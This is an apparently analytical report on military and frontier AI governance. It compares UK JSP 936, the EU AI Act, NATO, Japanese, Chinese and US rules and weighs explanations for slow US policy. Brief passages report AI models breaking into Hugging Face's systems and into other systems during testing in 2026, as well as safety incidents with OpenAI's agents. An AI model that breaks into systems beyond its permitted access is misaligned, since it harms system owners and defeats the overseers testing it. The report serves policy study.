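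JSP 936 also requires the ministry to halt development or deployment safely if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, and not to resume until it can manage the risk. The ministry must withdraw from use any fielded system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The Pentagon's general software rules contain no such duty to stop. However, the British rule does not name the official who gives the order, which could matter a great deal during a battle.

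### How far Britain has put the rules into practice

Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each part's board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The officers set up procedures and training but do not test or certify systems. They resemble the Responsible AI leads in the Pentagon's components, except that the British officers must account for their organisation every year.

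The UK Ministry of Defence describes its progress as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics by October 2025, and a minority were not yet using AI. The officers wanted more dedicated staff, particularly in the larger organisations. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the remark that "Responsible AI is not free" and a reminder to budget for training and technical assurance. The ministry does not appear to publish how much it spends on either.

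The compulsory rules also allow some leeway. The cover note calls them in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", and a team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

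The ministry concluded that its governance matched its level of AI activity, but it based this on the organisations' own statements. Its ethics panel includes outside critics and had met ten times by October 2025, though it advises on policy and does not approve systems. GAO's audit of the Pentagon also relied on surveys, but GAO is independent of the Pentagon and published unwelcome results, such as the seven empty posts.

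### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

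- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The proposal targets frontier models and does not mention weapons. Its first guardrail is close to what Trump's Memorandum 11 calls "steerable" and "controllable", and the companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire outside auditors. The four ideas should therefore be acceptable in Washington. Making them binding would be much harder, because G20 agreements are normally political commitments and the group includes China and Russia as well as the United States.

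It is also uncertain whether anyone knows how to keep the promise. The AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That is an argument for funding research and standards before negotiating the promise's wording. Burnham asked the institute to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government's latest Budget put another £500 million into a broad package that includes testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

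Britain still has no general AI law. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the announcement did not include an AI bill. If a developer refused to let the institute test a model, the government would have no AI statute it could use to compel access.

### The European Union's AI Act

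The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright and regulates "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, or as safety components of products such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order.

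Industry and member states complained that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so companies could not know how to prove they complied. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay. The final version of the proposal took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms the new dates for high-risk systems.

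| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Because the standard of evidence was missing, the EU postponed duties that had not yet begun, whereas Trump dropped existing duties before their replacements were ready.

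The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are stronger than anything in US law. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) links this threat to the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but it had apparently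 not recalled a model by early December.

Capacity may limit EU enforcement more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third as many as the British institute's technical staff. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Gao also reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named their main contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

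The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers private suppliers as well as armies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies it on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law governs military action. A system for detecting tanks would therefore be exempt if its maker sold it only to armies, but a version sold to police forces would have to comply.

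The EU AI Act exempts national security but not public security, and Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, notes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A drone that watches a border for both soldiers and smugglers, for example, serves both purposes. Armies may still benefit indirectly from the Act, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, and a frontier model on general sale must meet the Act's requirements regardless of who else buys it. But the Act gives EU institutions no power to check how a European army uses the model.

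### NATO and Japan

In 2021, NATO members adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, these closely follow the Pentagon's five principles of 2020. The NATO principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to apply them and whether to stop using a system.

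A certification standard could be more useful than the principles because it would let one ally rely on another's tests. If the British Army borrowed American tank-finding software today, its Responsible AI officer would have to be satisfied separately that it met British policy. The need for a standard is growing as allies share systems. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven for its own military command. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a standard in 2023 and hoped to finish within the year, but JSP 936 still described it as under development in November 2024, and no finished version appears to be public.

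Japan's Ministry of Defence published guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the equipment it develops. Officials first sort each project by how much the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which screens out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a technical review of matters such as reliability, transparency and human responsibility. A drone that hunts freely for targets in a valley might win approval under the US directive but would probably fail the Japanese review unless a human had more control over its attacks. The ministry reviews its own projects, though, and the guidelines deal mainly with research and development, so they offer less protection once a system is in the field. Australia's Department of Defence followed with *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which covers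 every stage of a system's life.

### China's public rules and its private ones

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering it to people in China. Regulators publish lists of the registered services, which numbered more than 300 by the end of 2024. They can also order a company to suspend a service.

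Chinese authorities have also published pass marks, which US officials have not. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a developer must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Many of the questions test for politically forbidden content, so passing is little evidence that a model is reliable at anything else. An error rate of 10% would also be far too high for a targeting system. Even so, the builder and the checker both know beforehand what counts as a pass, which is one of the five tests.

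A separate AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of risks. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version discusses people losing control of AI, and models that help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The registration rules do not apply to organisations that use AI without offering it to the public, so neither the rules nor the framework gives outsiders a way to judge military systems.

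China has mostly issued diplomatic statements on military AI. A December 2021 position paper called for weapons to stay under human control, and since 2018 China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. But it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. A weapon would have to be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and change its behaviour by learning. The ban would not cover a drone that its crew could recall, for example.

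Outsiders can verify some of this by reading the registration lists and standards, testing Chinese open models, and studying military procurement notices and weapons on parade. They cannot see test results, accident reports or the rules that commanders follow, and China's armed forces have published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. The forces might have strict unpublished limits or hardly any, so foreign planners have to allow for both.

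### International declarations on military AI

In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing states agree to test military AI within well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is in effect a summary of Pentagon policy for other countries to adopt. By late 2024 about 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and Japan but not China or Russia. It is not binding, and nobody checks whether these states comply.

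A second series of declarations has come from summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.

| Summit | States that endorsed its main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The US position has changed at the United Nations too. In December 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. In November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution in committee, which 156 states supported.

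These refusals do not directly weaken any American safeguard, because Directive 3000.09 remains in force whatever the United States signs. The texts were also weak enough that a careless state could sign them without changing anything. The harm is mainly diplomatic, since US officials will find it harder to persuade other countries to adopt senior reviews of autonomous weapons while the United States declines to endorse much milder principles. The non-binding Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear launch is now one of the few statements on military AI that the United States and China have made together.

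No treaty deals specifically with military AI, but the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Britain, China and Japan are parties. The United States is not, though the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. Such a review may reject a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the treaty sets no maximum error rate and leaves each state to judge its own weapons.

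### Where the United States is ahead and behind

| | Does the rule bind? | Does it cover military use? | Who checks? | With what money? | Who can halt use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directives bind the Pentagon; companies submit models voluntarily | Yes | Mostly the component that buys the system; senior officials for many autonomous weapons | $336 million in 2026 for testing weapons of all kinds; about $10 million for CAISI | Senior officials can reject an autonomous weapon; no clear duty for other AI |
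| Britain | JSP 936 binds the ministry; companies submit models voluntarily | Yes | The ministry's own organisations; the AI Security Institute for commercial models | £66 million a year for the institute; no figure for defence | The ministry must halt unacceptable systems; the institute cannot stop a release |
| European Union | A law binds companies | Not if use is exclusively military | The AI Office and national authorities | 36 staff in the evaluation unit | The Commission can restrict or recall models |
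| NATO | Political commitments | Yes | Each member | No separate figure | Each member |
| Japan | Guidelines direct the ministry's projects | Yes, mainly in development | The ministry | No separate figure | The ministry can stop a project |
| China | Registration binds companies; the safety framework is voluntary | Registration does not; military rules are mostly secret | Regulators, for public services | Not published | Regulators can suspend public services; unknown for military AI |

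The United States has the most developed published procedure for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, how a weapon selects targets determines whether named senior officials must approve it, whereas under Britain's JSP 936 the approver depends on how the project team rates the risk. The Pentagon also faces more outside scrutiny, because GAO publishes audits of it and Congress has written some of its AI duties into law. The EU's AI Act does not cover military AI, and Britain's Parliament has passed no comparable requirement.

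The United States is behind Britain on written safety rules for military AI other than autonomous weapons. Britain's JSP 936 has been in force continuously since November 2024, while the US presidential list of required checks ceased to apply in June 2026. Britain also explicitly requires withdrawing a system that does not behave as intended. Part of its lead may come from having less AI to govern, which makes rules easier to keep. Some British defence organisations do not use AI yet, while the Pentagon has hundreds of uses for it.

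The United States also has less legal power over commercial models than the EU, and it gives its civilian testing institute less money than Britain gives its own. But it can apply informal pressure more effectively than either, because most of the leading developers are American and want to sell to its government. The EU must enforce its law against companies based abroad, and Britain depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

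## Explanations for the slow development of US policy

US policy on military AI has developed faster in some areas than in others. The Pentagon has had a rule on autonomous weapons since 2012, but it publishes no limit on how often any AI system may fail. Trump withdrew the main checks on other high-impact AI before officials had written replacements. Officials and researchers have offered at least five explanations, each of which implies a somewhat different pattern of policy development.

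| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition with China | Leaders remove checks that cause delay, especially when China seems close |
| Immature science | Rules are strict where engineers can measure performance and vague where they cannot |
| Dependence on a few companies | Rules are weaker for frontier models than for systems the government can build or replace |
| Unstable institutions | Policies lapse when offices move or leaders change, even if nobody opposes them |
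| A changed meaning of "safety" | Officials use the language of safety without asking for the evidence engineers used to require |

Other people reject the premise. Some think existing rules already cover AI, and others think binding rules would be premature.

### Competition with China

This argument has four premises: the military that adopts AI fastest will gain a large advantage, China is close behind, checks take time, and arriving late would be worse than fielding a system with faults. Hegseth is its most prominent supporter. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, he wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wanted new commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants to remove "blockers" in areas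 including testing and certification, though the wording does not make clear whether he objects to the tests or to whatever delays them.

*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) says the strategy rests on a single premise, that whoever "learns and fields the fastest wins". The Navy makes the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A Navy "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

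The argument for skipping tests can be right in a war. Suppose a brigade loses five soldiers a month to unspotted tanks, and a system that finds tanks would save four of them. Delaying its use for a three-month test in fog would lead to 12 deaths. In peacetime the same delay would cause no deaths, and the test might prevent an attack on an ambulance in the next war. An official who always reasons as if at war will skip the test in both cases.

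In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the premises. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead lasts only months, it is not worth giving up safeguards to get one. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to weapons testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China's public behaviour does not obviously suggest it is racing the United States to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to start if Americans insist that it is.

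Supporters can reply that a few months' lead could decide a short war, and that public behaviour reveals little about secret programmes. China might also be racing to field military AI without racing to build superintelligence. These replies are reasonable, but they do not show that the drawbacks of a particular test outweigh its benefits.

Competition explains Hegseth's choices better than it explains some other events. In June 2026 Trump ordered new reviews and test methods even though, as Klare reports, Chinese companies seemed close to matching Claude Mythos. Fear of a rival can evidently lead a government to add safeguards as well as remove them. The United States also set its limits on accidental nuclear detonation in 1968, during an arms race with the Soviet Union. By then, however, it had tens of thousands of warheads and so could accept some delay, whereas officials who think the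 AI race is close may feel they cannot.

Companies face similar pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. This weakens the safeguard of voluntary government review, which relies on companies being willing to wait.

### Immature science

One explanation is that the Pentagon's rules are vague because precise ones would be impossible to apply. Such rules require a measurable standard, and nobody can yet state and verify a failure rate for a general-purpose model across all its uses.

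*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) supports the factual part of this argument, finding that current certification procedures suit conventional systems and provide few measures specific to AI. For example, engineers might train a weapon on many landscapes but field-test it only in temperate Europe. It could then perform badly in the tropics, and repeated adjustments to improve its European results could make it worse elsewhere. Kuntz's report on the Pentagon's lack of forecasting tools also supports this part of the argument, and an essay in Just Security argues that military AI often has no agreed benchmark of fitness for service.

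Simmons-Edler and colleagues nonetheless want new rules now, requiring extra oversight of any system that depends on machine learning and helps decide or advises on the use of lethal force. Officials could apply that rule to the tank-finder without knowing its failure rate. They also wouldn't need the failure rate to apply other useful rules, such as a duty to test in fog or to withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably, which Britain already has. Nuclear engineers in the 1960s also lacked accident statistics, and they responded by changing the design of the weapons.

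Immature science only partly explains the pattern of US rules. It explains why the Pentagon has no single pass mark for chatbots, but the Pentagon also imposes few firm duties for simpler systems. Testers can measure how often narrow software mistakes an ambulance for a tank, yet the Pentagon has set no limit on that error rate. Procedures without a pass mark do risk producing paperwork rather than safety, but this does not explain why limits are missing where errors can be measured.

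### Dependence on a few companies

A few companies own the leading AI models and employ many of the people who understand them. If officials need those companies' cooperation to use and test the models, they may hesitate to impose requirements the companies dislike.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, November 2025) describes the government's dependence on AI companies from inside Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories. It says the government had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, mainly because it lacked computing facilities and a flexible buying process. It recommends closer partnerships with AI companies and does not blame them for weak rules, so it does not establish that dependence on them caused the weakness. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) presents the Anthropic dispute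 as a struggle over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on military AI.

That dispute is also the best objection to this explanation, because the government was willing to exclude a leading supplier and had several others to choose from. Dependence also does not make regulation impossible, since the European Union has legal power over many of the same companies despite having fewer leading developers of its own.

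The Pentagon has used its bargaining power to get fewer restrictions on use, but it did not get better evidence of reliability. It can replace one developer with another, but it still needs one of a small group of developers to explain how a model works. Dependence on these developers therefore seems to limit what officials can find out more than what they can order. This dependence hardly applies to the tank-finder, which a much smaller firm could build and the Army could test on its own ranges.

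### Unstable institutions

Safety rules take years to develop and need staff whose jobs are secure, but the Pentagon has reorganised its lead AI office twice since 2018, most recently by placing the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under its research chief. Authority is also widely spread. As of July 2025, the Government Accountability Office counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects and ten executive branch groups with a role in oversight or advice. The military has its own rules in addition to these. Presidents can also revoke directives, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when work has stopped.

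GAO, the DoD Office of Inspector General and the Congressional Research Service have each documented parts of this problem, though none presents it as the whole explanation. Officials dispute the effect of the latest move. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office "move much more quickly", but he was talking about delivering AI, not checking it. The office can also recover from delays, as it did when it eventually finished a plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy and the Inspector General then closed the related recommendation.

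Reorganisation may be a symptom of leaders' priorities rather than a cause of slow policy development. GenAI.mil grew rapidly during the same restructuring that left most Responsible AI posts empty. The Pentagon's leaders evidently protected the work they cared about most. Directive 3000.09 has also survived 14 years of changing leaders, although any of them could have revoked it.

Institutional weakness is a more convincing explanation for failures that nobody seems to have chosen. The Responsible AI Working Council, for example, stopped meeting under the Biden administration, which had just written detailed rules for national security AI. A charter and a fixed meeting schedule would have made it harder for officials to forget the council.

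### Did AI developers redefine safety?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI developers and "AI safety" organisations replaced older safety-engineering standards with weaker ones. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. In Starr's view, experts estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and democratic institutions decide how much risk the public should accept. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers could then try to show that a reactor stayed below whatever limit society chose.

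Khlaaf and West say that no public body has set such limits for AI, so companies and allied organisations stepped in and chose their own, citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. In the process they changed what several technical terms mean:

| Term | Meaning in safety engineering | Meaning in much AI work, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A system does not cause unacceptable harm in a specific use | A model follows human intentions and does not spread dangerous abilities |
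| Safety case | Evidence and argument that a system meets a limit set beforehand | A way to set the target, or a broad claim that a model will not cause catastrophe |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects and responds to it | Attempts to make a model produce harmful answers, which developers then try to block |
| Evaluation | Tests against the requirements of a particular job | General tests of ability |

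In the last step, defence officials adopt the new methods. Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They say the task force tested models' general capabilities instead of starting from military safety standards, and that it ended with a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". A commander who hears that a model has a "safety case" may then assume it meets the older standard.

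Other specialists have found the same difference in methods. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compared safety cases for frontier models with those in established industries. In an aerospace safety case, engineers argue that an engine is safe to use because they reduced its dangers throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. Safety cases for frontier models mostly come after development and rely on tests that found no problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that frontier safety cases similarly depart from the usual practice of listing hazards first, but also finds that the two approaches share some methods, such as building a large safety case from smaller ones.

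Feakins and colleagues think researchers intended to borrow from safety engineering but missed important parts of it, and that closer collaboration would help. Khlaaf and West also allow that the weakening may be inadvertent, although the word "co-option" suggests it was deliberate. Many AI safety groups want companies to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these groups are trying to speed up military adoption.

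The claim about US policy is harder to support than the claim about vocabulary. The thesis best fits the June 2026 review of frontier models, which measures hacking ability rather than fitness for a military task. It fits the Pentagon's own rules less well, because Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of particular weapons and the September 2026 software instruction requires benchmarks for particular uses. Neither sets a limit on failures, but the directive already lacked one in 2012, long before AI companies began to write safety cases. Hegseth loosened checks to gain speed and because he opposed suppliers' restrictions, and neither reason required a new definition of safety.

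Break-ins by AI models during testing in the summer of 2026 have weakened the claim that dangerous capabilities are speculative. Testing for such behaviour addresses a real hazard, and the military needs it as well as reliability tests.

Khlaaf has since argued that attention to companies' "red lines" distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI is inaccurate, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". Accuracy varies by model and task, and models have improved greatly, so the Pentagon would have to measure it for each use. But Khlaaf is right that the Pentagon needs to know how well a model performs, even if the supplier promises not to allow some uses.

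### Do existing rules suffice?

Some officials would say there is no gap to explain, because the law of war binds commanders whatever tools they use and the Pentagon already has legal reviews, operational testing and procurement rules. Hegseth came close to this view in a January 2026 speech, reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He defined responsible AI partly as AI that the department uses "within the laws governing the activities of the department". Tan makes a more limited case for keeping the weapons directive's definitions, with updates.

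The Army does not need a new law against attacking ambulances, because the law of war already prohibits it. But the law of war does not specify how often software may mistake an ambulance for a tank. Ordinary testing can measure how often this happens, but only if the testing takes place. GAO's survey found AI projects with no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials admitted projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

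Independent testing also has gaps. The operational test office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more fast-track weapons programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but by February 2026 it oversaw only a small share of them. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon seemed to have allowed for four contracts with frontier AI companies.

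Hegseth cut the test office and created a board to waive requirements. This weakens an argument his defenders could make, that these are failures to apply the rules, which new rules would not fix. Officials cannot rely on existing rules as the safeguard while making them easier to set aside. The argument is strongest for duties that Congress has written into law, because the board cannot waive statutes.

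### Would early rules lock in poor standards?

People who worry about premature regulation accept that there are gaps but think a binding rule could make them worse. If Congress had made the error rate of the best image classifiers of 2020 the legal standard, suppliers could now meet it with outdated software. Biden's reporting rule had a similar weakness because its threshold for training computation was fixed.

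Because of this concern, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed weapons rules expire after a year or two. For a related reason, Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards. Safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets a goal and lets the developer argue how a particular system meets it.

Fear of poor standards is a reason to keep technical details out of statute, but it does not justify having no binding duties. Congress could require every targeting system to have a failure limit, an independent test and an official with the duty to stop it, then let the Pentagon set and update the numbers. The Pentagon could still choose lenient numbers, which is a reason to require their publication, or at least their disclosure to Congress.

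### How long older safety regimes took

Khlaaf and West write that society can take "years or decades" to agree on acceptable risks. Other dangerous technologies took about that long to reach even an early milestone.

| Regime | Technology first in use | Early milestone | Years | Accidents beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | First bombs, 1945 | Numerical safety limits, 1968 | 23 | Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule |
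| British nuclear industry | First large power station, 1956 | Formal safety cases, 1965 | 9 | Windscale reactor fire, 1957 |
| US nuclear power | First large power station, 1957 | Trial safety goals, 1983 | 26 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| US aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | Federal certification of aircraft, 1926 | 23 | Many fatal crashes |

US policy on AI safety has not been unusually slow compared with the development of nuclear weapons safety. Only half the US nuclear stockpile had the improved safety design by 1990, 45 years after the first bombs. The Pentagon started Maven nine years ago and has offered chatbots to most of its staff for only a year. These milestones differ, and none marks a finished system. However, the US also withdrew safeguards before writing new ones, which is harder to excuse as a normal stage of development.

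The comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, because AI spreads and changes much faster. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, so safety engineers have time to study each one. Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models leaves safety engineers a few weeks to study each model.

Accidents helped drive all four regimes, but they were not the only cause. Aviation companies asked for federal rules in the 1920s because they thought the public would not fly without them. Generous and colleagues observe a "deep reluctance" to spend money on threats that may never materialise, which helps explain why governments often wait for a disaster before acting. Directive 3000.09 is an exception, since the Pentagon issued it without a known accident involving an AI weapon.

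An AI accident may also be harder to recognise than a nuclear one. Nobody could ignore the crashes at Palomares and Thule, but if targeting software mislabelled an ambulance, the resulting strike might look like the crew's mistake. Investigators would need records showing that the software had chosen the wrong vehicle. A demonstration can sometimes prompt action without a disaster. Trump ordered reviews of frontier models two months after a demonstration of Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026.
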